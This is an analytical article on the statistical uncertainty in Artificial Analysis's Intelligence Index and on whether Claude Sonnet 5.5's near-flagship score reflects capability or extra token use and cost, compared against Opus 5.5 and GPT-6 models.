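Artificial Analysis publishes 95% confidence intervals for the Elo ratings, but no margin of error for the index as a whole. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time.

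These intervals cover only part of the uncertainty. The firm states that the intervals on its video design test, which uses Elo ratings, reflect which comparisons it sampled, but not how results might vary with other tasks or repeated runs. The same is probably true of AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, where each model attempts every task only once. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research organization, tests most models 8 or 16 times on several of the benchmarks it runs and shows the uncertainty in its main chart.

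A margin of error for the index can still be estimated from the number of tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to do this with standard statistics. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the test's creators could have asked. A model's result then depends on chance both in which questions were asked and in how well the model happened to answer them on that attempt.

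If a test has *n* questions and the model attempts each one *K* times, the uncertainty of the average score is:

standard error = √((*V* + *L*/*K*) / *n*)

*V* measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and *L* measures how much its results on the same question vary between attempts. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on the full, imaginary set of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured score.

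Repeating the test reduces *L*/*K* but not *V*. Only adding questions can reduce both. A tester could therefore run a small test a thousand times, get a very stable score, and still have a poor estimate of how the model would do on other questions of the same kind.

Attempts vary because models choose their tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Artificial Analysis uses 0.6 for models that reason, unless the maker recommends another value. A temperature of zero would make the results more repeatable, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose. A model that answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time would, at zero, always get the first right and the second wrong. The attempts would no longer vary, but the differences between questions would be larger. In Miller's example,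 *V* triples.

### The margin of error on Terminal-Bench

When a model makes one attempt at each task and can only pass or fail, the formula becomes simpler. If *p* is the pass rate, then for 66 tasks and a pass rate of 60%:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 66) ≈ 0.06

This is 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, or 0.6 points on the index. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 72%, which is very wide for a test meant to separate the best models.

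The firm actually runs each task three times, which reduces the standard error if the model passes a task on some runs and fails it on others. If the model had a 60% chance of passing each task, the standard error would fall to 3.5 percentage points. If it always passed 60% of the tasks and always failed the rest, the extra runs would add no information and the standard error would remain at 6. The actual figure is somewhere in between. Miller uses an example in which the chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. For 66 tasks, this gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points after three runs, and more runs could not bring it below about 3.6.

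For a ranking, the uncertainty of the gap between two models matters more than the uncertainty of each score. If the models had done different tasks, each with a standard error of 6, the gap would have a standard error of 8.5. But they did the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection would have lowered both scores. Miller's formula takes this into account:

standard error of the gap = √(*A*² + *B*² − 2*rAB*)

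*A* and *B* are the standard errors of the two scores, and *r* is the correlation between the models' results on each task. If the models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, *r* is close to 1 and the standard error of the gap is small. It falls from 8.5 percentage points when *r* is 0 to 6 when *r* is 0.5 and 3.8 when *r* is 0.8. Miller expects some positive correlation even between unrelated models, because some questions are hard for all of them.

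With a correlation of 0.5, Astra's lead of 7.1 percentage points over Fable 5.1 is only slightly larger than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 19.2 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is more than three standard errors, so it almost certainly reflects a real difference.

Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three percentage points between two models, even if each model got the same result every time it attempted a question. That figure contains a small arithmetic error. The variance in the example should be 1/12, not 1/9, so the correct number is about 730, which is eleven times as many questions as Terminal-Bench has.

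Counting how many tests each model wins can mislead for the same reason. In an example Miller invented, a model called Galleon beats its rival by 2.5 percentage points on a mathematics test but loses by 3.1 on a coding test and by 2.7 on a multilingual one. Only its win is statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance by the usual 95% standard. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions, while the coding test has 164. The multilingual test has 2,500, but they are the same 250 questions in ten languages.

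### The margin of error of the whole index

The same method gives a rough standard error for the index. The table below assumes one attempt per task and a pass rate of 50%, where the standard error is largest. It leaves out the two tests with Elo ratings and AA-Omniscience's non-hallucination rate, which adds very little uncertainty.

| Test | Tasks or questions | Standard error on the test (percentage points) | Standard error on the index (points) |
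|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 | 0.62 |
| CritPt | 70 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| SciCode | 288 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| AA-LCR | 100 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the three small tests at the top. The errors partly cancel out, because a model that is lucky on one test may be unlucky on another. Adding the squares of the errors and taking the square root gives a total standard error of 1.1 index points. This rises to 1.2 if we guess that the Elo ratings on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA each have a standard error of 50. If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between their index scores also has a standard error of 1.2 points.

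This estimate is too high in one respect, because the firm runs Terminal-Bench three times and GDP.pdf and CritPt five times each. But it may be too low because it treats every task as independent. The 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase belong to only four projects, and a model that misunderstands a project's files may do badly on many of its tasks. SciCode's subproblems also come in groups. When Miller allowed for such groups in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on one reading test tripled. If the same happened to AA-Briefcase, the standard error of the gap would rise from 1.2 to about 1.6 index points.

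None of these figures include mistakes in the tests or the grading, which affect every run in the same way. For example, the 16 wrong answers that the firm corrected in AA-LCR could have moved a model's index score by up to 0.8 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when it replaced several graders in August, scores rose slightly but the order of the models stayed largely the same. This is consistent with most grading errors affecting all models about equally, in which case the gaps between models are more reliable than the scores.

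### Gaps of two, three and five points

Opus 5.5 leads Astra by five points, which is about four times the standard error of 1.2 and about three times the higher figure of 1.6, so chance is very unlikely to explain the lead.

Sonnet 5.5's three-point lead over Astra is 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real too, but this is less certain. If the standard error were 1.6, the lead would fall just short of statistical significance. Rounding could also have made a lead of just over two points look like three.

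The two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 is harder to interpret. It is 1.7 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of 0.4 points for Sonnet 5.5 to a lead of 4.4 for Opus 5.5. *evalci (2026)*, a paper about a software library for Miller's methods, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are also not statistically significant. The analysis corrects for the number of comparisons, since comparing enough pairs of models will produce some large gaps by chance.

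However, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are both Anthropic models and may well pass and fail many of the same tasks. If the correlation between their results is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the standard error of their gap falls to about 0.8 points, and a two-point lead becomes statistically significant. A two-point gap between an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model would be weaker evidence of a real difference if their results were less correlated.

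If the tasks stay the same and only the models' attempts vary, the standard error of the gap is roughly 0.7 points under Miller's assumption about difficulty, or slightly more with the Elo tests. Opus 5.5 would therefore probably lead again if the firm repeated the same ten tests, though Sonnet 5.5 would have a better chance of matching it on new tasks of the same kind.

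## The case that a mid-priced model came close to the flagship

In one release, Anthropic's Sonnet model went from 13 points behind Opus to two points behind on version 4.3.2 of the index, at the same price. In its launch post, reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., Artificial Analysis put Sonnet 5.5 "just 2 points behind Opus 5.5 (max)" and then warned about its record token use. 24/7 Wall St. added that users would hardly notice the difference on most real tasks. The index is weak evidence for that claim because it doesn't measure how users experience a model.

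Anthropic made a more modest claim. Its launch post calls Sonnet 5.5 a "faster, lower-cost complement" to Opus 5.5 and mostly compares it with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5.5 writes at least 30% faster than Sonnet 5 and is the first Sonnet to beat *Pokémon Red* using only screenshots. The next day, the cloud engineer Aleinikov (2026) went through Anthropic's charts in *Claude Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5* and found Sonnet 5.5 within about two points of Opus 5.5 on most of the benchmarks. Anthropic chose those benchmarks, but it had little reason to choose ones that made its more expensive model look unnecessary.

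Anthropic also treated Sonnet 5.5 as a more dangerous model than its predecessors. It judged the model's cybersecurity abilities comparable to those of Opus 5, and for the first time it gave a Sonnet model the kind of cyber safeguards it had developed for its most capable models. This is harder to dismiss as marketing, since safeguards inconvenience paying customers. However, Opus 5 was the previous flagship, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the new flagship matched or beat it on every cyber evaluation in the document. Anthropic's evidence therefore puts Sonnet 5.5 level with the previous flagship in cybersecurity, but it is a weaker guide to how close the model is to the current one.

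### Results on individual tests

The table below gives exact figures for the four models. Anthropic supplied the first row of Terminal-Bench results and the GDPval-AA ratings, and Artificial Analysis measured the other results on tests in the index. The last row comes from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard* (2026). Vals AI, another testing firm, ran all four models on an older edition of Terminal-Bench that is not part of version 4.3.2. A dash means the table has no figure from that source.

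| Test | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 4.3.2 | 56 | 58 | 53 | 48 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's figures | 70.6% | 66.4% | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, independent figures | – | – | 59.1% | – |
| GDPval-AA (Elo), Anthropic's figures | 1,844 | 1,846 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 68.5% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (not in the index) | 83.15% | 87.64% | 87.27% | 83.15% |

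Anthropic's post says that Sonnet 5.5 scores two points below Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA. These are Elo points, so the match with the two-point gap on the index is a coincidence. The two models are practically level on this test, since a gap of two Elo points means that a judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work in about 50.3% of comparisons. That gap changes the index by only 0.01 points.

Sonnet 5 was rated 1,449 on the same test, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026). Sonnet 5.5 is 395 Elo points higher, which means that judges would prefer its work about 91% of the time. That improvement adds 2 points to its index score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the rise from 10.3% to 70.6% adds another 6 points.

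If Artificial Analysis got similar results, these two tests account for about 8 of the 18 points that Sonnet gained. The other 10 came from tests that make up 80% of the index, so Sonnet 5.5's scores on them must have risen by an average of 12.5 percentage points. This supports the view that the model became better at many things, not just at one programming test.

### Where Opus kept its lead

Opus 5.5's lead did not come from GDPval-AA. On Anthropic's figures, Sonnet 5.5 was ahead on Terminal-Bench by 0.4 index points after weighting, so Opus 5.5 would have needed a lead of about 2.4 points across the other eight tests to finish two points ahead.

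AA-Briefcase, which has the largest weight of any test, may not have helped Opus 5.5 either. By October, Sonnet 5.5 reportedly held first place on it with a rating of 1,812. If Sonnet 5.5 was already ahead in September, Opus 5.5 must have earned its whole lead on these seven tests:

- AutomationBench-AA
- SciCode
- AA-Omniscience
- GDP.pdf
- AA-LCR
- Humanity's Last Exam
- CritPt

Together they make up 65% of the index, so an average lead of 3.7 percentage points would have been enough. On all of them except AutomationBench-AA, the model answers a written prompt without tools. Opus 5.5 therefore probably knew more facts, reasoned better about science or read documents more carefully, while Sonnet 5.5 kept up with it on long tasks with tools. This inference rests on a few results and would be weaker if Opus 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5.5 on Terminal-Bench when Artificial Analysis ran the test.

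### Where Sonnet's lead over Astra came from

Terminal-Bench explains less of Sonnet 5.5's three-point index lead over GPT-6 Astra than headlines might suggest. Even with Anthropic's figure of 70.6%, Sonnet 5.5 would be 11.5 percentage points ahead of Astra on the benchmark, which would account for 1.2 points of the index lead.

AutomationBench-AA cannot have added much, because it has a weight of only 5% and Astra already scored 68.5% on it. If Sonnet 5.5 had scored 80%, it would have gained 0.6 index points on Astra.

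AA-Briefcase is the most likely source of the remaining 1.8 points. To gain all of them there, Sonnet 5.5 would have needed a lead of 240 Elo points over Astra, which corresponds to winning about 80% of their comparisons. Sonnet 5.5 probably beat Astra on some of the other tests as well.

### Two figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0

The 70.6% reported in the news for Sonnet 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is Anthropic's own measurement. In October, the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded on that benchmark was reportedly 67%, by another model. If so, Artificial Analysis's figure for Sonnet 5.5 was at least three or four percentage points lower than Anthropic's.

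Part of the difference may be chance. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks three times. Anthropic probably ran each one five times, since all three of its percentages are possible with five runs and none is possible with three. Sonnet 5.5 would then have passed 233 of 330 attempts, Opus 5.5 219 and Sonnet 5 34. Under Miller's assumption about difficulty, the difference between a three-run result and a five-run result for the same model has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Chance could therefore easily explain a gap between 67% and 70.6%, but a much lower result from Artificial Analysis would need another explanation.

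The harness is one possible explanation. Artificial Analysis runs every model in mini-swe-agent, while a company can test its model in whichever harness suits that model best. The harness affects how much of the terminal's output a model receives and what it can do after a command fails. A model trained in one harness may waste steps in another.

The effort setting may also matter. Artificial Analysis tested Sonnet 5.5 at max, which is not always the best setting. Aleinikov points out that on FrontierCode, a test of changes to real software projects, Sonnet 5.5 scored lower at max than at xhigh, a lower setting. A company that reports its model's best result across all settings will therefore sometimes report a higher score than a tester who always uses max. Constantin says that Opus 5.5's 66.4% came from its highest setting, while Aleinikov says it came from its best one, which may not be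 the same.

Sonnet 5.5's safeguards are another possible cause. In normal use, they pass higher-risk cybersecurity requests to Sonnet 5. Artificial Analysis lists Sonnet 5.5 without a fallback, so the safeguards may have blocked some of Terminal-Bench's security tasks. Each task is worth 1.5 percentage points, so two or three blocked tasks could account for the difference if Anthropic ran the test without the safeguards.

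None of these explanations could account for the jump from Sonnet 5. Chance and a more favorable harness might add a few percentage points, but not 60.

The comparison with Opus 5.5 depends less on the absolute scores than on whether Anthropic tested both models the same way. Sonnet 5.5 passed 14 more attempts out of 330, a lead of 1.3 standard errors. If the testing was the same, this lead is too small to show that Sonnet 5.5 is better at these tasks, but it makes a large advantage for Opus 5.5 unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for these 66 tasks allows an Opus lead of at most about two percentage points.

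Vals AI found the opposite order on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it ran every model in the same harness, Terminus 2. Opus 5.5 came first. Sonnet 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Sol, behind GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The scores are consistent with three runs of each of 89 tasks, which would mean Sonnet 5.5 failed 12 more of its 267 attempts than Opus 5.5 did. The test is close to saturated, and only 4.5 percentage points separate first place from seventh, so chance could easily change the order. Still, the result is a reason not to say that Sonnet 5.5 has overtaken Opus 5.5 at terminal work.

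### First place on AA-Briefcase

Sonnet 5.5's reported lead on AA-Briefcase is better evidence for this reading than its Terminal-Bench score. A customer might expect to need a flagship for long, messy projects like those in AA-Briefcase, and Anthropic could not easily have trained a model for the tasks because they are secret.

A rating of 1,812 is 812 points above the reference model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort. On the usual Elo scale, a model with that lead would win about 99% of comparisons against the reference model. The rating converts to a score of 65.6%, which adds 9.8 of the 15 index points available from this test.

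Bias in the judging probably doesn't explain why Sonnet 5.5 beat Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5, one of the three models that compare submissions, might be biased towards writing that resembles its own. But Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 both come from Anthropic, so any such bias should help them about equally. It could have helped Sonnet 5.5 against Astra, although GPT-5.6 Sol is also a judge and might be biased towards OpenAI's model.

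However, the rating combines presentation, analysis and rubric results, and Anthropic says that Sonnet 5.5 is good at design. Sonnet 5.5 could therefore have come first because its files looked better, even if Opus 5.5's analysis was at least as good. Artificial Analysis also charts the three parts separately, and for a customer who cares about analysis, that chart is more useful than the combined rating.

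The tasks are also more clearly defined than a consultant's job. The instructions give the exact names of the files the model must deliver. If something is unclear, the model can state its assumptions when it submits its work, but someone else has already decided what the problem is and what the result should look like.

### What Anthropic says Opus is still better for

Constantin reports that Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 clearly stronger than Sonnet 5.5 at open-ended work that requires sustained judgment.

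Almost every task in the index has clear limits, because a program or another model has to grade the result. If Opus 5.5 is better at deciding what to work on, or at noticing halfway through a project that the original plan was wrong, the index has few ways to measure that. This may be the best objection to the claim that the two-point gap means the models are nearly equal. The ranking could be accurate for the tasks it covers and still understate the difference between them.

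Anthropic's public evidence for Opus 5.5's advantage is thin. In the launch post, one early tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. In another test, the model had to shorten the loading times of every page in a web app. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements and also changed how the app behaved. The results are impressive, but they compare Opus 5.5 with engineers or with an older model. Sonnet 5.5 came out six days later and might have managed the same jobs.

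Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep the two models distinct, because it charges twice as much per token for Opus 5.5. But it has seen far more of both models' work than any outside tester, so its advice deserves some weight. A customer with a large budget would still do better to try both models on a few of their own open-ended projects.

Aleinikov warns that using Sonnet 5.5 for the routine parts of a job and Opus 5.5 for the hard parts works less well than it sounds. The two models can't read each other's stored reasoning, so a program that switches between them mid-conversation loses the earlier model's reasoning each time. The software reports no error, and the user may never find out. Opus 5.5 would then start on the hardest part with the visible messages but not the reasoning behind them. It is safer to give each model a separate task from start to finish.

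### What a single total hides

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index may not apply directly to every use, and it publishes separate indexes for finance and accounting, strategy and operations, law, engineering, and economics. The finance and accounting index uses seven of the ten tests in version 4.3.2 and leaves out Terminal-Bench, SciCode and CritPt. An accountant who chose Sonnet 5.5 for its Terminal-Bench score would be relying on a test that the firm does not count for accounting.

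How often a model guesses is even easier to overlook, because the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience determines only 5% of the total. Suppose Opus 5.5 gave a wrong answer to 20% of the questions it failed to get right, and Sonnet 5.5 to 60%. That difference alone would produce the gap between them in the September ranking. A customer who asks for facts without checking them would notice it every day, but a programmer whose code has to pass automatic tests might never notice it.

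If Sonnet 5.5 guessed much less often than Opus 5.5, it would be the safer choice for factual questions despite its lower total score.

Artificial Analysis's separate AA-Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100, shows the effect of guessing more clearly. It rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores questions that a model declines, so a model with as many wrong answers as correct ones scores zero. The cautious model in the earlier example scores 20 (50 correct answers minus 30 wrong ones). If it guesses instead of declining, its score drops by 12 points to 8, while its Intelligence Index score drops by only 1.6 points.

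## The case that the score was bought with extra tokens

When Artificial Analysis announced Sonnet 5.5's score of 56, it warned that the model had used more output tokens per task than any other it had tested. Opus 5.5 used about 119,000 per task at max effort, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), so Sonnet 5.5 must have used more. 119,000 tokens is roughly 90,000 words, the length of a novel, at about three quarters of a word per token.

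GPT-6 Astra scored 53 with far fewer output tokens than Sonnet 5.5. Astra costs $50 per million output tokens and $3.26 per task, so it can't have used more than about 65,000 output tokens per task, even if its input had been free. Sonnet 5.5 used at least 1.8 times as many as Astra.

Sonnet 5.5 may have taken second place, close to Opus 5.5, because it worked longer rather than because it is nearly as capable. A model that keeps working can check its calculations, try again after a failed command and polish its slides, and Artificial Analysis lets every model write as much as its maker allows. If extra work explains the score, a customer who runs Sonnet 5.5 at a lower effort level gets a weaker model than they would expect from the ranking.

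The extra tokens also take time. *Claude Sonnet 5 (Low)の知能、性能、料金の分析*, from Artificial Analysis, gives Sonnet 5 a speed of 66 tokens per second. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5.5 is at least 30% faster, or about 86 tokens per second. At that speed, 119,000 tokens take 23 minutes, not counting the time the model's tools need. In Willison's failed pelican drawings, Opus 5.5 wrote 128,000 tokens in just under 20 minutes, or at least 107 per second, so it would need less than 19 minutes for its 119,000. The comparison is rough because the speeds come from different testers on different days, but at max effort Sonnet 5.5 may well take longer than Opus 5.5, even though Anthropic sells it as the faster model.

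The record doesn't imply that Sonnet 5.5 also costs more to run than any earlier model, although 24/7 Wall St. read it that way, because some models cost much more per token. Fable 5.1 costs five times as much as Sonnet 5.5 per output token, and Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.1's cost at $7.63 per task.

### How the firm calculates cost per task

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost, time and output tokens per task in June, and described each as a model's total divided by the number of tasks. The firm now weights the average in the same way as the index:

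cost per task = *w*₁*C*₁/*n*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂/*n*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*C*₁₀/*n*₁₀

*C* is the cost of running the model on a test at list prices, *n* is the number of tasks in the test, and *w* is the test's weight in the index.

Artificial Analysis spent $8,708 running the whole index with Opus 5.5, which generated 260 million output tokens. That is $0.89 for each of the 9,750 tasks, but the weighted figure is $5.98 because the long agentic tasks are few but heavily weighted, while the 6,000 short questions in AA-Omniscience make up 62% of the tasks and only 15% of the weight. If each AA-Briefcase task cost $20, for example, that test alone would add $3.00 to a model's weighted cost per task.

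So $5.98 is not what a typical request to Opus 5.5 costs. A customer who asks short questions will pay far less, and one who gives the model whole consulting projects will probably pay more.

Output tokens also account for less of the cost than the warning about Sonnet 5.5 might suggest. Opus 5.5's 119,000 output tokens per task cost $2.38 at $20 per million. Input cost the other $3.60, or 60% of the total.

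### Cached input and the break-even point

Input costs so much in agentic tasks because a model retains nothing between turns, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation each time, including the instructions, the files the model has opened and the results of its earlier commands. To avoid reprocessing the same text, companies store the processed version in a cache and charge much less for reading it. Willison notes that more than 90% of the input tokens in long agentic conversations come from the cache.

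Sonnet 5.5's token prices are half of Opus 5.5's, and so is its price for writing to the cache ($2.50 per million tokens for five minutes' storage, compared with $5). But reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens for both models.

Opus 5 cost exactly 2.5 times as much as Sonnet 5 at all four rates, so Sonnet 5 was cheaper until it used 2.5 times as many tokens. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20, as Franzen reported, but cut the other three prices by only 20%.

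Suppose cache reads make up a share *c* of what Opus 5.5 costs on some job. With the same tokens, Sonnet 5.5 costs (1 + *c*)/2 times as much as Opus 5.5. It therefore loses its advantage when it uses 2/(1 + *c*) times as many tokens of every kind:

| Cache reads as a share of Opus 5.5's cost | Sonnet 5.5's cost with the same tokens | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% of Opus 5.5's | 2.00 times the tokens |
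| 20% | 60% | 1.67 times |
| 40% | 70% | 1.43 times |
| 60% | 80% | 1.25 times |

Output made up 40% of Opus 5.5's cost on the index, so cache reads made up at most 60%. The break-even point was therefore between 1.25 and 2 times the tokens.

These figures assume that Sonnet 5.5 uses more tokens of every kind in the same proportion, but extra turns are worse than that. Each turn makes the model read everything that came before, so the number of cached tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Imagine a task in which every turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, half written by the model and half returned by its tools:

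| | Opus 5.5, 100 turns | Sonnet 5.5, 100 turns | Sonnet 5.5, 125 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.63 |
| Cache writes | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.31 |
| Cache reads | $0.99 | $0.99 | $1.55 |
| Total | $2.49 | $1.74 | $2.49 |

Here Sonnet 5.5 loses its whole price advantage by taking 25% more turns. With 200 turns, it would cost $5.48, more than twice as much as Opus 5.5.

Longer reasoning is cheaper than extra turns. With the same input as Opus 5.5 on the index, Sonnet 5.5 would have to write 2 to 3.5 times as many output tokens to cost as much, depending on how much of the input came from the cache.

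The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of Sonnet 5.5's cost in the September ranking. If it had used the same tokens as Opus 5.5, it would have cost between $2.99 and $4.79 per task. It wrote more than Opus 5.5, so it probably cost more than that, unless it finished in fewer turns. It was probably still cheaper than Opus 5.5, but by less than half, and it may not have been cheaper at all.

### Sonnet 5.5 against the OpenAI models

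The comparison with OpenAI is worse for Sonnet 5.5. All the models in this table ran at max effort, and the scores are from version 4.3.2.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | About $3 to $5 with the same tokens as Opus 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48 | $1.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | $1.99 |

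The firm reported Astra's $3.26 on version 4.3, but the figure still holds, because the later updates changed only the grading.

Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol have the same prices for input, output and cache reads, so any difference in cost comes from the tokens they use. Sonnet 5.5's output alone cost at least $1.19 per task, more than GPT-6 Sol's total of $1.05. If Sonnet 5.5 read as much input as Opus 5.5, it cost at least about three times as much as GPT-6 Sol, for eight more points.

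GPT-6.1 Sol made the comparison even less favourable to Sonnet 5.5, coming within four points of it at $0.72 per task. According to Artificial Analysis, no cheaper model matched GPT-6.1 Sol's score at any of its effort levels.

GPT-6.1 Sol also shows why output tokens are a poor guide to cost. It used 10% to 30% more of them than GPT-6 Sol, but cost 31% less per task. OpenAI had halved the price of cache reads, but that could explain the whole saving only if cache reads made up more than 60% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. GPT-6.1 Sol probably also used less input, perhaps because it finished in fewer turns.

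Sonnet 5.5's tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, but its cost per task was probably about the same or higher. At best, it was slightly lower. Sonnet 5.5 scored three points higher than Astra, but customers who chose it for its token price may have saved nothing, at least at max effort.

### Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 5.5 costs less

Anthropic claims in its launch post that Sonnet 5.5 typically needs "far fewer tokens" than Sonnet 5 for the same work and costs up to 30% less per task. The two models have the same token prices, so the whole saving has to come from using fewer tokens. But in Artificial Analysis's tests, Sonnet 5.5 used more output tokens per task than every earlier model, including Sonnet 5.

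Effort levels are the most likely explanation, because the same thing happened with Opus 5.5 six days earlier. Anthropic said the model cost 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Digital Matters attributed the saving to a 20% cut in token prices and a change in the default effort level from high to medium. At max effort, Opus 5.5 used 63% more output tokens than Opus 5 (119,000 per task versus 73,000) and cost more. At medium effort, it matched Opus 5's best score for a little over a fifth of the cost.

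Sonnet 5.5 had no price cut, and its default effort level is high, not medium. Anthropic's "up to 30%" is a maximum, not an average. Still, Sonnet 5.5 could easily use fewer tokens than Sonnet 5 on everyday work and far more at max effort. Anthropic's claim and the record would then both be true, but only the record would apply to the score of 56.

### What each effort level scores

Sonnet 5.5 reportedly scored 20 points lower at low effort than at max effort on version 4.3, which would put its low-effort score at about 36. Sonnet 5's results show how much the dollar cost can vary across such a range. Its high-effort figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, which uses the version 4.3 tests.

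| Effort level | Sonnet 5, score | Sonnet 5, cost per task | Sonnet 5.5, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | $0.51 | About 36 |
| High | 32 | $1.79 | Between low and max |
| Max | 38 | Above high | 56 |

For Sonnet 5, going from low to high effort added eight points and multiplied the cost by 3.5.

Sonnet 5.5's second place depended on the max setting. At low effort, it would have finished well behind GPT-6 Sol at max, and even at its default it may have scored below Astra. But Opus 5.5's first place also depended on max effort, which added about seven points to its medium-effort score of about 51 and cost at least four times as much. The ranking therefore compares both models at expensive settings, where extra tokens raised both scores.

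However, extra tokens don't explain most of the improvement over Sonnet 5. If the 20-point range is right, Sonnet 5.5 led Sonnet 5 by about 12 points when both ran at low effort, so about 12 of the 18 points it gained at max would not depend on long reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because "low" is a setting rather than a fixed number of tokens, and Sonnet 5.5 may use more tokens at low effort than Sonnet 5 did.

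Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Sonnet 5.5 far outscored Sonnet 5, supports the same conclusion. In the firm's tests, Sonnet 5 scored only 5% at high effort, and it still failed almost all the tasks at max effort, with no limit on its working time. The older model mostly lacked the ability to turn a lot of tokens into finished work.

OpenAI's results also show that a model can score higher without using more tokens. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol at every rate, but only 1.6 times as much per task, so its token use, valued at the same prices, was about a third lower. It still scored six points higher. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis also found that Astra used fewer tokens, but the two models scored the same. Sonnet 5.5 used more tokens than Opus 5.5 and scored lower.

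The extra tokens probably explain why Sonnet 5.5 came so close to Opus 5.5, but not why it is so much better than Sonnet 5. If Anthropic had limited it to Opus 5.5's token use, it might have finished three or four points behind instead of two. A return to a 13-point gap would be surprising.

### The dispute over Sonnet 5 in June

Anthropic had faced the same criticism three months earlier over Sonnet 5. At max effort, the model scored 53 on version 4.1 of the index, three points behind Opus 4.8, then the flagship. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reported that Sonnet 5 cost $2.29 per task, about 15% more than Opus 4.8 and nearly twice as much as Sonnet 4.6, even though the firm used the same token prices for both Sonnet models.

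The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* gives the other two costs as $1.97 for Opus 4.8 and $1.20 for Sonnet 4.6. The article argues that Anthropic's models become more expensive with each generation while their list prices stay the same. It calls on AI companies to publish the cost of a standard task, since token prices alone mean less and less.

Cached input probably added to the rise in cost. Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6. If all its token use had grown by 40%, its cost would have risen from $1.20 to $1.68, but it rose to $2.29. On AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, Sonnet 5 took about three times as many turns as Sonnet 4.6, and each turn meant reading the whole conversation again. On GDPval-AA, Sonnet 5 also took about six times as many turns at max effort as at low.

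Some of the extra tokens may come from a change in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, rather than from extra work. Waters (2026), in *Anthropic Intros Lower-Cost Claude Sonnet 5*, reports that the new tokenizer Anthropic introduced with Sonnet 5 can turn the same text into up to 35% more tokens. The Decoder describes a similar change with Opus 4.7, for which a community analysis of 483 submissions found 37% more tokens per request. If Sonnet 5.5 uses the same kind of tokenizer, its token count overstates how much more it wrote than OpenAI's models. The customer still pays for every token, so this doesn't affect the cost comparison.

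The Decoder was right that costs can rise even when the token price doesn't, but customers were paying less than the $2.29 figure. The firm had used Sonnet 5's standard prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic was charging introductory prices of $2 and $10 until 1 September. At the introductory prices, Sonnet 5 cost about $1.53 per task, 22% less than Opus 4.8 and 27% more than Sonnet 4.6.

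The higher price apparently never took effect. Digital Matters still listed Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 on 24 September, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* gives the same prices without an end date, and Sonnet 5.5 kept them. Customers therefore probably never paid more per task for Sonnet 5 than for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5.5's September cost was already calculated at $2 and $10, so there is no similar discount to lower it.

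### Who should pay for max effort

Neither the score of 56 nor its cost matters much to customers who keep the default effort level or choose a lower one. They would need to compare the models at the settings they use.

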